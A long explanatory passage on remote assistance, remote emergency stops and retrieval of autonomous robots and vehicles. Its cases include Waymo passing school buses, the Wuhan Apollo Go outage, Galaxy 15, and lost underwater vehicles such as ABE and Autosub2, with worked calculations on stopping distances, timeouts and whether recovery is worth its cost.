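Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office reasonably regards this case as evidence against that claim. The car's own check is good at catching some errors, such as a suggested path with a cyclist in it, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. It is much weaker when the assistant supplies a fact that the software couldn't establish itself, such as whether the signals were active.

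Even so, the car could give its own evidence some weight. Suppose its sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and an assistant answers such questions wrongly once in 50 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high a risk for driving past a bus that is loading children. A second "No" from an independent assistant would reduce it to about 0.4%, and an empty car would lose very little by waiting for it. A company could not do this for every question, though. In the invented fleet, two answers per request would keep about 63 of the 70 assistants busy even on a normal day. Second opinions are better reserved for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone.

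The reason the assistant said "No" is still unknown. Markey's office wondered whether the person lacked an American licence or had received outdated images over a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so a foreign licence or an overseas connection probably doesn't explain the answer, but the images could still have been late or unclear.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), while Koopman expects 12 to 24 (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). In November 2026 NHTSA began a separate review of Waymo's school-bus recall, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus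 Safety Violations* (2026).

### Asking bystanders

Some robots can ask people who are already there. Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors around an archaeological museum in Lincoln, England, did this for years. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, analysed its failures from January 2019 to October 2022. Lindsey had by then travelled more than 1,300 kilometres over 446 days of autonomous operation. When it got into certain kinds of trouble, it asked visitors for a specific action:

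| Problem | Request to visitors | Cases | Visitors helped | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Give the robot a slight push | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| Emergency button pressed | Release the button | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| Stuck near an obstacle | Pull it away | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Lost its position | Fetch staff to return it to its charger | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| Inside a closed area | Fetch staff to push it out | 44 | 34% | 0% |

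Visitors solved 72% of these problems, but only 41% of those that didn't involve the bumper. The bumper result may also be slightly overstated, because the robot counted any movement of its wheels as a push, perhaps including accidental ones.

Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that people help more readily when the request is easy to understand. This fits most of the table, particularly the two requests to find a member of staff, which hardly ever worked. It doesn't explain the emergency button, which is easy to release but stayed pressed about half the time. Some visitors may have walked off, and others may have been wary of touching a safety control or wanted the robot to stay put.

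The robot can also learn from the help it gets. In earlier work, the same researchers had Lindsey record how people steered it out of places where its navigation typically failed, so that it could handle similar places alone. Motional likewise uses plans that its assistants have reviewed as training data. In both cases, the help people give can reduce later requests, provided it was correct.

### When safety must not depend on an answer

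Asking for help suited Lindsey because waiting was harmless. A robot that stands in a gallery for an hour is a nuisance, but the museum's staff will eventually find it. Bystanders could also give most of the help without judging whether something was dangerous. A remote assistant is similarly useful when a driverless taxi has already parked and someone needs to check whether a passenger left a door open.

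Remote help is too slow for avoiding collisions. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 42 metres during a three-second wait for an answer. Waymo says its cars' requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions. After one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the NTSB found that the car had braked to a stop by itself. A remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

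Aurora has a good rule for the many cases between these two. Its trucks must stay safe if no assistant responds for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. The rule also needs to cover people outside the vehicle, because the Waymos that waited at dark junctions were fairly safe for their passengers but not for the person waiting for the ambulance.

A driverless taxi could treat an unanswered request for help as a fault, just as a spacecraft's command-loss timer treats a long silence. After 30 seconds, say, the taxi would stop waiting and move out of traffic if its sensors showed a clear path. But a car that may have hit someone, as in the Cruise crash, should stay where it is, so the company has to send a person quickly.

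Where a remote assistant's wrong answer could injure someone, one assistant alone should be able to keep a vehicle stationary, but not to send it past a hazard that its sensors still indicate.

Smart Cities Dive quotes a proposal that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulations of different emergencies. The simulations would be most informative if they included one run in which no assistant answers and another in which some of the answers are wrong. If a fleet blocks fire stations in the first run or passes school buses in the second, it depends on its assistants for safety, whatever the company calls them.

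## Stopping a robot from a distance

Remote assistants mostly respond to requests from robots. Sometimes people have to stop a robot that has sent no request, perhaps because it is driving towards a gas leak or because engineers have found a dangerous defect in the whole fleet. The stop has to work even if the robot's main software has failed.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

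| Category | What happens | Effect on a field robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | A slow tracked robot halts; a drone falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | A legged robot sits down before its motors go limp |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | A drone hovers; an arm keeps holding its load |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. In category 2 the motors keep their power, so a faulty controller could set the machine moving again. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but the controller can't manage how the machine stops. A car with its drive power cut will coast unless something applies the brakes. Category 1 needs a working controller for the few seconds that braking takes. Engineers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed time, even if the machine is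 still moving.

The categories cover what happens to the power but not where the machine ends up. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that even in a factory, stopping halfway through an action can create a new danger. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes between withdrawing a robot's permission to work and a fault in the robot. This distinction is useful in the field because a robot that has only lost permission may be working perfectly. It can usually clear a junction or close a fire door behind it before it stops, while a robot with failing brakes may have to stop wherever it can.

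### Commands and renewed permission

An operator can stop a distant robot by sending it a command, but if the link has failed, the command never arrives and the robot keeps going.

The alternative is to let the robot move only while it keeps receiving a signal. This signal, called a heartbeat, is sent several times a second, and the robot stops if the next one doesn't arrive in time. A person can therefore stop the robot by ending the signal, and losing the connection also stops it. Boston Dynamics' software for Spot, the legged robot that inspected the JET fusion reactor, works this way. A program has to check in at regular intervals, and if it misses the deadline, Spot sits down and cuts the power to its motors.

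The two methods lead to different stopping distances. Suppose a robot travels at 10 metres a second and brakes at 4 metres a second every second:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m

The robot also covers 10 metres for every second that passes before it starts to brake. If a command takes 0.25 seconds to arrive and the heartbeat timeout is 0.5 seconds, the distances are:

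| Event | Time before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| A person sends a stop command over a working link | 0.25 s | 15 m |
| The link fails and the timeout expires | 0.5 s | 17.5 m |
| A person ends the heartbeat over a working link | 0.75 s | 20 m |
| A person sends a stop command over a failed link | No limit | The robot doesn't stop |

The third case is the slowest of those that work, because the last heartbeat takes 0.25 seconds to arrive and the robot can then keep moving for another half second. It therefore makes sense for the operator to send a command and end the heartbeat at the same moment, so that the robot stops in 15 metres if the link works and still stops if it doesn't. None of these figures includes the operator's reaction time, and a one-second hesitation adds 10 metres in the first and third cases.

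### Why a shorter timeout causes more unwanted stops

Shortening the timeout reduces the distance, but radio links often drop out briefly, and the robot can't tell a brief gap from a permanent failure until it has waited. Suppose a robot's link has ten gaps an hour, with an average length of 0.2 seconds, and a gap is equally likely to end at any moment no matter how long it has lasted. The share of gaps that outlast a timeout of T seconds is then exp(−T / 0.2), which gives these results:

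| Timeout | Distance after the link fails | Unwanted stops per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 14.5 m | 3.7 an hour |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m | 0.8 an hour |
| 1 s | 22.5 m | One in 15 hours |
| 2 s | 32.5 m | One in 2,200 hours |

Cutting the timeout from 1 second to 0.5 shortens the stopping distance by 5 metres but makes unwanted stops 12 times as frequent. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would make about 820 unwanted stops an hour instead of 67.

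How long a robot should wait after losing its link, and what it should do then, depend on what the link is for. A robot that a person steers by video needs a short timeout, since nobody can steer it around an obstacle once the picture freezes. A driverless taxi avoids obstacles without help, so it can wait much longer and then pull over instead of braking in its lane.

The table treats each robot's gaps as independent, which they may not be. If one server sends the heartbeat to the whole fleet and stays down for longer than the timeout, every robot stops at about the same time. Renewed permission protects people from a robot that no longer receives commands, but it adds a shared cause of failure.

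### Flight termination

An aircraft can't simply halt, so its equivalent of an emergency stop is to end the flight. Rockets and large drones on test ranges usually carry a *flight termination system* with its own receiver and battery. If the vehicle leaves its planned corridor, a safety officer sends a coded signal that shuts down the engine or sets off explosive charges. This protects people because range staff have already cleared the area where the wreckage will fall. Over a city, ending the flight might do more harm than letting the aircraft continue.

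A remote shutdown system must work separately from the aircraft's ordinary controls. In July 2019 a 95-kilogram drone, a scale model of the Alauda Airspeeder racing craft, stopped responding to its pilot at Goodwood aerodrome in southern England, and the kill switch had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace that airliners use on their way to Gatwick, and came down when its battery ran out. It landed about 40 metres from occupied houses, according to the British Air Accidents Investigation Branch. European product rules for some classes of commercial drone now require a termination device, independent of the automatic flight control, that forces the aircraft down.

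Some rockets can end their own flight without a radio link, but engineers have to settle all the rules before launch. Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 has carried a computer that compares the rocket's position with fixed limits and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. Other rockets need a command from the ground to continue. In January 2017 the Japanese space agency, JAXA, lost the data signal from a small SS-520 rocket about 20 seconds after launch. JAXA withheld the command to ignite the second stage, and the rocket fell into the sea.

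### Galaxy 15

A machine can also be dangerous, or at least troublesome, when it keeps working and can't be switched off. The company Intelsat kept its television satellite Galaxy 15 at a fixed position above the equator. On 5 April 2010 the satellite stopped responding to commands. Its transmitter stayed on as it drifted east, past other satellites that used the same frequencies. It could pick up and rebroadcast signals meant for those satellites, so their operators had to rearrange their transmissions as it passed.

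Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 well over 100,000 commands without success. In December the satellite lost its orientation towards Earth, its solar panels no longer kept the battery charged, and its electronics shut down and restarted. On 23 December, after more than eight months, it accepted commands again. Galaxy 15 and the drone at Goodwood stopped only when their power ran out.

A command-loss timer, like the one on Cassini, could have shortened the episode. After perhaps a week without a valid command, the satellite could have restarted its receiving equipment and then switched off its transmitter. If the timer expired by mistake, it would interrupt television for Intelsat's customers, but a week would make that unlikely because an operator in contact with its satellite can easily send one command in that time.

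### The Wuhan outage

The opposite problem occurred in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when a large number of driverless Apollo Go taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the road and stayed there. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and sent officers out alongside Apollo Go's staff. In a statement early the next morning, the police blamed a suspected system failure. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports the police as saying that passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt.

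Reports differ on how many cars stopped. A traffic officer said at least 100 in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A column published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. Carscoops (2026) gives about 200, and Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* refers to hundreds. The officer's figure has the clearest origin. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024, so the outage may have affected a minority of them.

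Some cars stopped in fast lanes with their hazard lights on. Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, citing Wired, reports at least three crashes. In one, a driver swerved around a stationary taxi and the driver behind had too little time to avoid the taxi. Another driver's dashboard camera recorded at least 16 stopped taxis in 90 minutes.

The passengers could open the doors, but those on fast roads had nowhere safe to go. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, whose taxi stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed his trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice message gave the cause as a "network issue". The taxi left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a 20-minute journey took almost two hours. Apollo Go offered him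 free travel and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about three US dollars) each.

In another taxi, the screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out without help, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The service had enough staff for ordinary days but was evidently overwhelmed, much as Waymo's hotline was during the San Francisco blackout.

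### Competing explanations for the Wuhan outage

Most accounts attribute the stoppage to a lost connection. Apollo Go's customer service referred to network problems, and industry insiders told The Paper that a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars, according to EVMagz. The July column on 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, states as fact, without citing a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped in place under a minimal-risk policy. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software.

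Carscoops instead attributes the outage to a stop command. According to an unnamed source, Baidu's engineers instructed the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. The claim is unconfirmed, and the article doesn't say which outlet, if any, first reported it.

No official cause had appeared by 23 July, when *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, noted that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details. In August, 凤凰网 described the event as a cloud system failure but cited no source. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" in prepared remarks in May, but not the outage, according to the text in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

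A lost connection is a slightly better-supported explanation than a mistaken stop command. The customer service statement and the voice message both came from Baidu, so they aren't independent evidence. Zhu's argument from the simultaneous stops is reasonable, but a mistaken command would also have stopped many cars together. Lu's taxi moved again once the SOS system responded, which suggests that its driving system still worked, but this could have followed either a restored connection or a lifted stop order. The cars' logs should show which explanation is right, since they would normally record whether a message arrived or a timer expired.

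If a timeout stopped the cars, Baidu needs to change what they do when it expires. If engineers stopped them with a command, Baidu needs to restrict who can send one and to how many cars. In either case, the cars should have left the fast lanes before stopping if they could still drive. Zhu also argues that they should have pulled over.

### The licence freeze and the return to service

Accounts differ on whether the service was running the next day. Customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, while TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported a citywide suspension. The service then stayed closed for months.

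In April three ministries met officials from cities with driverless vehicles and ordered them to inspect their own programmes. The industry ministry announced this, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that China had also stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. This meant companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide continued to run their existing services.

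The review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities had started issuing licences again. One of the first went to the company Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents had been photographing Apollo Go cars on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside. On 3 August people could again book rides in three of the city's districts, about four months after the outage.

The rules may also change. According to the July column, a draft mandatory standard finished in June requires a driverless car to control itself sensibly with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the authorities have proposed road-safety legislation setting out manufacturers' responsibilities. The draft standard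 directly addresses a lost connection, but it would do less about a mistaken command, which arrives over a working connection.

### What a remote stop needs

The stop signal should reach the motors or brakes by a path that bypasses the robot's main software. On a ground robot, this could be a separate receiver that triggers spring-loaded brakes. A second radio adds little if both radios pass their messages to the same frozen program. However, a simple separate circuit can't choose a good place to stop. A sensible approach is to send the main software a command to pull over first, and have the separate circuit stop the vehicle if it hasn't begun to pull over within a few seconds.

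Commands also need *authentication*, a way for the robot to verify who sent them. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate, along with a number that never repeats, so that the robot can reject a recording of an old command. If each robot has a different key, one stolen key exposes one robot instead of the fleet. Heartbeats need the same protection, since a forged one could keep a robot moving after its operator had withdrawn permission. Authentication can't prevent someone from jamming the radio, so the robot's response to losing contact must be acceptable to the operator at any time and place.

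Authentication can block a legitimate stop. If a security certificate expires unnoticed, every robot may suddenly reject every command, so the operator should renew certificates early and test them like any other part. A physical stop button on the robot shouldn't require a password, because the person who needs it may be a trapped bystander who doesn't know it.

One remote assistant should be able to stop one vehicle immediately. A person who can stop 1,000 could block traffic across a city by selecting the wrong menu item, and anyone who stole that person's login could do the same on purpose. An operator could let one person stop up to ten vehicles and require a second person's approval for more. Getting that approval might take a minute, so a higher limit makes sense for emergencies confined to a small area, such as a fire in one street.

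Even an authorised fleet stop is usually safer in stages. The operator first stops accepting new trips, then sends the vehicles somewhere they can park, starting with a small group to check that the command works. In the Wuhan outage, there were at least three crashes among 100 to 200 stopped cars, a rate of 1.5% to 3%. At that rate, stopping 1,000 cars in their lanes instead would cause roughly 15 to 30 crashes.

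Suppose instead that the 1,000 cars park at a steady pace over an hour, and that nobody hits a parked car. They drive for 500 hours in total with the defect that prompted the stop. Stopping them all at once is better only if the defect causes more than 15 to 30 crashes in those 500 hours, or one every 17 to 33 hours. If each of those crashes does 100 times as much harm as a typical collision with a stopped taxi, the threshold is about one every 1,700 to 3,300 hours. Few defects cause crashes that often. Cruise's lowest estimate for crashes like its own in 2023 was one every 10 million miles, which is several hundred thousand hours of driving at city speeds. The Wuhan crash rate is uncertain because it comes from one evening, but it would have to be a large overestimate to change this conclusion for most defects. An immediate stop is more likely to be right when someone has taken control of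 the vehicles, because the number of crashes could then rise very quickly.

Operators need to test a stop channel because it can fail without anyone noticing. If it fails once in ten years on average and is tested once a year, each failure stays hidden for about six months, so the channel is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%. A heartbeat system partly tests itself, since a broken link stops the robot, but that doesn't show whether the brakes would hold on a slope.

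A test also has to include the last step, when the command takes physical effect. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in April 2023, the termination system activated after the rocket lost control, but the rocket didn't break up until about 40 seconds later because the charges did too little damage to its tanks. A test of the electronics alone would have missed this. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's permission at random points in its work, comparing what it does with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. Random timing matters because a robot that stops well on a straight road may stop badly halfway through a turn.

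Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Under the rules for emergency stops, releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. The same should apply to a fleet, so that a restored heartbeat doesn't set 1,000 cars moving at once. If 70 assistants each take ten minutes to check a car, checking all 1,000 takes almost two and a half hours, so the operator should begin with cars that have passengers inside or are blocking a fast road.

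### EU rules from January 2027

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, will require part of this for machinery from 20 January 2027. It covers *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning mobile machines that can ensure their essential safety functions in their working area without constant interaction with an operator, such as weeding robots. It excludes vehicles that need approval under the EU's road-vehicle rules, such as driverless taxis.

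Manufacturers of these machines must, where relevant, provide a *supervisory function* that lets a person monitor the machine from a distance without watching it permanently. The regulation sets several conditions:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, moving and positioned, and an alert when a present or impending danger requires intervention.
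- The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are operational.
- The machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while it carries out the supervisor's orders.
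- The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

These duties concern the machine's design. The regulation doesn't set how many machines one supervisor may oversee, which was the weak point in San Francisco. It does require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, and the loss of a wireless connection must not lead to a dangerous situation. Machinery that a person drives by remote control must also stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

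The last condition for autonomous machines differs from the Chinese draft standard, under which a car should be able to cope when remote help fails. A weeding robot can stand in a field overnight until its supervisor's screen works again, but a taxi on an elevated ring road first has to get out of the traffic. A similar rule for road vehicles would need to let them keep driving until they had parked.

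## Retrieving a disabled robot or leaving it behind

When nobody can get a robot working again, its operator has to collect it or leave it where it is. To collect it, people must find the machine, reach it, make it safe to handle and move it. Ran's crew couldn't find their robot. At Fukushima, TEPCO knew where its stranded robots were but couldn't send anyone in to fetch them.

### Finding a silent machine

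A satellite beacon calculates its position from navigation satellites and reports it through a communications satellite. Seawater blocks these radio signals, so the beacon is useful only once a vehicle has surfaced. Underwater, searchers rely on sound. Some vehicles carry a pinger, which sends out pulses until its battery dies. Others save energy with a *transponder*, which replies only when it receives a pulse from the ship. The delay before the reply gives the distance:

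distance = speed of sound × delay / 2

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so if the vehicle's reply arrives 4 seconds after the crew sends a signal, the vehicle is 3 kilometres away. One measurement doesn't give the direction, but the crew can usually work out the position by measuring again from two or three other places.

The Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE), a deep-sea research vehicle, had several of these aids, and they didn't share a battery. On 5 March 2010, on its 222nd dive, ABE had descended 3 kilometres to the seabed off Chile when its ship lost contact. Stanway (2010) reports that the team checked their own equipment, then sent abort commands to two transponders, each in its own glass sphere with its own battery. Either could have made ABE drop its weights, but neither replied. Someone suggested that ABE was stuck under an overhang, which had happened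 before. A timer would then have made it back out, but the team stayed until after the timer would have run out and heard nothing.

Another timer, also with its own batteries, should have released the weights about an hour after the planned end of the mission. ABE would have needed two to three hours to rise, and the team expected it to drift as much as 1,400 metres on the way up. A radio beacon would then have guided the ship to it on the surface, but the crew heard only static.

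Searchers have to move quickly because the area where a drifting vehicle might be grows fast. If a vehicle drifts 1,400 metres in three hours, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 6 square kilometres. After 24 hours at the same speed, the circle is 64 times as large, or nearly 400 square kilometres. Knowing the direction of the current narrows the search area considerably.

### Making it safe and moving it

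An underwater vehicle can release its ballast and float to the surface, where people can reach it. Some vehicles have a backup that needs no electronics, a metal link that corrodes in seawater and drops the weight after a set number of hours. On land, people have to go to the robot, and whatever disabled it may also block their way.

A stopped robot can start again without warning. If it stopped because it lost its communications link, it may resume its route when the link returns. An underwater vehicle that restarts beside a boat can spin its propeller next to someone's hands. The operator needs to cancel the mission before anyone touches the machine. The crew should then disconnect the motors using an external switch or plug, because a distant operator's screen may show an old status or the wrong robot.

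A lithium battery can still be dangerous after the motors are disconnected. A damaged cell can heat itself until it catches fire and ignites the cells next to it, and a battery may reignite hours or days after firefighters have put it out. Crews should store a damaged robot well away from buildings and other vehicles. In an underwater vehicle, a leak can short-circuit the cells and produce gas inside the sealed hull, which may then burst open when a technician loosens it. A pressure-relief valve reduces this danger.

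The robot needs strong points for a hook or rope. At sea the crew has to attach a line from a moving deck, so some large vehicles release a nose section that floats away with a line attached. Many ground robots have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails. These stop the robot from rolling down a slope, but they also prevent people from pushing it out of the way. A manual release lets people move the robot, but someone has to block the wheels before using it. Recovery crews often put electric cars on a flatbed truck, because towing one with its driven wheels on the road can turn the motor and damage it.

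### When retrieval is worth the cost

An operator should attempt a retrieval if

p(V + H) > C

Recovery is worth attempting when p(V + H) > C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the machine and its data, H is the harm that removal would avoid, and C is the cost, including the risk to the rescuers. If V + H is $500,000 and C is $150,000, the attempt breaks even at p = 150,000 / 500,000 = 0.3. With a 40% chance of success, the expected benefit is $200,000, which exceeds the cost. With a 20% chance, it is only $100,000, so the operator should leave the robot.

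V is the robot's value after retrieval, which can be far below its purchase price if seawater has ruined it. V also includes any data still on board and the value of learning what went wrong, so an operator with five more robots of the same design may reasonably spend more on retrieving a wreck than the wreck could sell for.

The risk to rescuers can change whether an attempt is worthwhile. If the attempt in the example carried a 1% chance of killing someone, and the operator valued preventing a death at $10 million, C would rise by $100,000 and the break-even chance would rise from 30% to 50%. Many operators would refuse to take such a risk for a machine, whatever the calculation showed. For them, the rule is useful only for attempts that are already acceptably safe.

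The chance of success also falls as a search goes on. Say there is a 60% chance that the robot is in the search area, and one day of searching finds it half the time if it is there. The first day has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the robot is in the area drops to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43%

so the second day has only a 21% chance, and the third about 14%. With V + H at $500,000, those three days are worth $150,000, $107,000 and $68,000. If a day costs $100,000, the crew should search for two days and then stop, even though the money already spent may tempt them to continue.

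A search that uses few resources can continue much longer. NASA last heard from Spirit, the rover with the memory fault, in March 2010, after it had become stuck in soft soil. JPL kept sending it commands until May 2011. No one could retrieve the rover, but trying to restore contact took only some antenna time, so even a small chance of success justified the effort.

### Autosub2, ABE and Ran

Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica in 2005. *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (Fazackerley, 2005) reports that the £1.5 million vehicle got into trouble on its second dive beneath the ice and tried to float up, but had 200 metres of ice above it. Because nobody could recover it for examination, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) estimates the likelihood of different causes instead of naming one. It lists an abort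 command and a loss of power as equally likely. The underlying fault most probably arose in manufacturing or assembly (52%) or maintenance (25%), with design at 14%.

No one could inspect the machine, so these percentages are judgements, more useful for deciding what to check than for explaining this loss. The inquiry recommended paying particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring. It also criticised the lack of a formal risk assessment. The centre carried one out before sending Autosub3 under the ice in 2009.

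ABE's team had no wreck to examine either, and its best explanation was that a glass sphere had imploded. ABE carried ten hollow spheres. At 3,000 metres the pressure is about 30 million pascals, and a 17-inch sphere encloses about 0.035 cubic metres, so its collapse releases roughly

30,000,000 × 0.035 ≈ 1 million joules

which agrees with Stanway's figure of almost a megajoule. One implosion would probably have set off the others, with more energy in total than three sticks of dynamite. The difficulty is that the people on the ship should have heard or felt this, and they didn't.

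An implosion is still a more plausible explanation than three separate failures on the same dive, because it would have caused all three. The transponders and the last timer had separate batteries, which protected them against a loss of power but not against a nearby implosion. Fox News put ABE's value at $1.1 million.

The cause of Ran's loss is the least certain of the three, because its crew had no contact with it when it failed. The university had used Ran for five years and about ten expeditions. *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) notes that the university still had trained staff, spare parts and the equipment for launching a vehicle from large ships. The insurance did not cover the full price of a replacement, because the insurer made deductions and prices had risen. Kongsberg's *New HUGIN for the University of Gothenburg to Replace "Ran"* says a donation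 from the foundation Voice of the Ocean made up the difference. Insurance gives an owner less reason to search for a lost machine, but it can't replace the data on board or show why the machine failed.

### Fukushima's robots and Argo's floats

A robot stuck in a reactor can block the route for the next one. In April 2015 a snake-like robot stalled inside the containment vessel of unit 1, and TEPCO cut its cable and left it there. In February 2017 the company pulled a cleaning robot out of unit 2 after about two hours, because radiation was degrading its camera and it might have failed in the path of the next robot. That second robot went in a week later, lost the use of a track, and stayed inside.

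Withdrawing the cleaning robot early was sensible. It could still move, so p was high and C was low. If it had failed, TEPCO would have needed another robot to remove it, with a good chance of losing both.

Argo, an international programme of roughly 4,000 profiling floats, avoids most decisions about retrieval by planning to leave its floats in the sea. Each float drifts at a depth of about one kilometre, then descends to two kilometres and rises to the surface every ten days or so to send its measurements by satellite. After several years the battery runs down and the float stops reporting.

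A basic ocean float costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a research ship can cost that much per day. By the time the float fails, it is near the end of its life and has already sent nearly all its data, so there is little to gain from recovering it. But if an underwater vehicle stores its data until it returns, losing it near the end of a mission can destroy weeks of work. Sending data in stages reduces that loss where the vehicle can surface.

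| Machine | Probable cause | Attempt to find or recover it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub2, 2005 | Abort command or power loss, probably from an assembly or maintenance fault | Recovery impossible under the ice shelf | Total loss and a formal inquiry |
| ABE, 2010 | Implosion of a glass sphere | Acoustic commands, then listening for a radio beacon | Total loss, no wreck to confirm the cause |
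| Ran, 2024 | Unknown | Acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones | Total loss, partly insured |
| Fukushima robots, 2011–2017 | Damaged cable, stuck or broken tracks | Location known, radiation too high or retrieval too difficult | Left in the buildings |
| Argo floats | Battery exhausted | None planned | Left in the sea and replaced |

Leaving dead Argo floats in the ocean is acceptable only because each one does very little harm. A float weighs a few tens of kilograms and contains metal, plastic and batteries. The harm adds up over thousands of floats, but collecting them by ship would burn a lot of fuel and could easily do more environmental damage than it prevented.

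### When police and firefighters move the taxi

Leaving a driverless taxi in the road is almost never acceptable, and recovery is very likely to succeed because people can usually reach the car. People disagree about who should move it and how quickly. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which emergency workers took control of a Waymo and moved it out of traffic.

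In August 2025, a fire slowed traffic on a motorway near Redwood City, California, and a Waymo car got stuck while trying to get around stopped vehicles. Remote assistants couldn't free it, so a Waymo employee asked that officers at the scene drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian summary of the reporting, says a highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

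Waymo has its own roadside crews and local towing partners, and it uses DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers leave open. It would not disclose how often each group steps in. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Carroll, the head of emergency management, said police had helped clear Waymos from at least four junctions during the blackout. She called this "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

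Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked to be able to switch off the driving system and move a car, and that it did not want this to become the default. The company also said it had trained 1,000 emergency workers in the city. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city's supervisors, objected that this only prepared them to do Waymo's job better. His objection is fair, but the training is still useful, because a firefighter whose engine is stuck behind a stalled taxi can't wait for the company's crew and someone at the scene has to know how to move it. That doesn't justify using the fire service when there is no emergency. In his post for Stanford CIS, Smith describes the work of emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin as effectively a subsidy to the companies.

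Training police officers to drive a stopped robotaxi to the kerb doesn't help when its battery is flat, because the car then has to be towed. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that the tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and some removals took three to four hours. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) adds that Waymo's staff needed the fire department's help to clear the cars.

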